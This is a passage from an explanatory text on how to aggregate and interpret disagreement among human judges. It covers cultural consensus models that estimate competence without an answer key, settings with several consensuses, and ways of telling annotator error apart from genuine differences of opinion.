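$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.25 \times 0.25}{0.95 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.75 \times 0.75} \approx 0.68.$$

The method has found the best informant without an answer key, which avoids part of the difficulty of choosing Hume's qualified judges. For larger groups, *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, estimates competence from the main pattern in the table of agreements (its leading eigenvector) and weights everyone's answers accordingly.

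The method's drawback is that it assumes the consensus answer is correct, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out. This assumption is reasonable for (d), because a tipping custom is largely a matter of what people in Seoul expect of each other. It is a poor assumption for the opening year, because everyone may be wrong about it. For taste, the estimate of competence measures how conventional a person is, so a diner who enjoys noisy dining rooms would get a low score even though she reports her own taste accurately. The method also needs answers to many questions, so it can't be used on (d) alone.

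There may also be more than one consensus. If jurists from the four Sunni schools answered questions about disputed rulings, a model with a single answer key could treat some schools as badly informed. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) uses an extension of the theory that allows several sets of shared answers. This would suit the rulings better because it could show that the jurists' disagreements follow the positions of their schools.

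### When disagreement is a finding

Some disagreement is plainly noise, as when workers overlooked the error that placed the Hudson River in Dubai. Researchers can learn something about the text or its readers from other disagreement, and they have a few ways to distinguish the two kinds.

Letting judges see each other's reasons can help distinguish oversights from differences of opinion. Judges usually correct an oversight when someone points to the relevant line of the source. In *FaithBench*, discussion raised agreement a great deal, although Bao and colleagues encouraged confident judges to hold their ground. This test can mislead on questions of taste and morals, since a forceful colleague may talk someone out of an opinion without showing that it was mistaken. Researchers should therefore also keep the labels from before the discussion.

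Researchers can also look for patterns in the disagreements. Lapses of attention should be scattered across judges and items. If the same judges keep siding together, and they share a region, a religion or an interpretation of the word "frontcourt", the division is probably real. Researchers need enough judges to see such a pattern. Mickus and colleagues concede that with only five judges per item, some of their splits might have disappeared in a larger group.

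They also reviewed 200 labels from ten judges, including the five fastest, and could think of a sensible reason for each label. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the disagreements, but the test is lenient because a determined reader can find a reason for almost any label. Reasons written by the judges themselves would be stronger evidence.

The right response to a split depends on the sentence. If the five residents divide three to two over the opening year, someone should recheck the business register. If they divide over the atmosphere, more research won't resolve it, but the description could say that some diners love it and others find it dreary. If they divide over whether the restaurant is the best in town, their disagreement shows that (f) is false, because (f) is the claim that everyone agrees.
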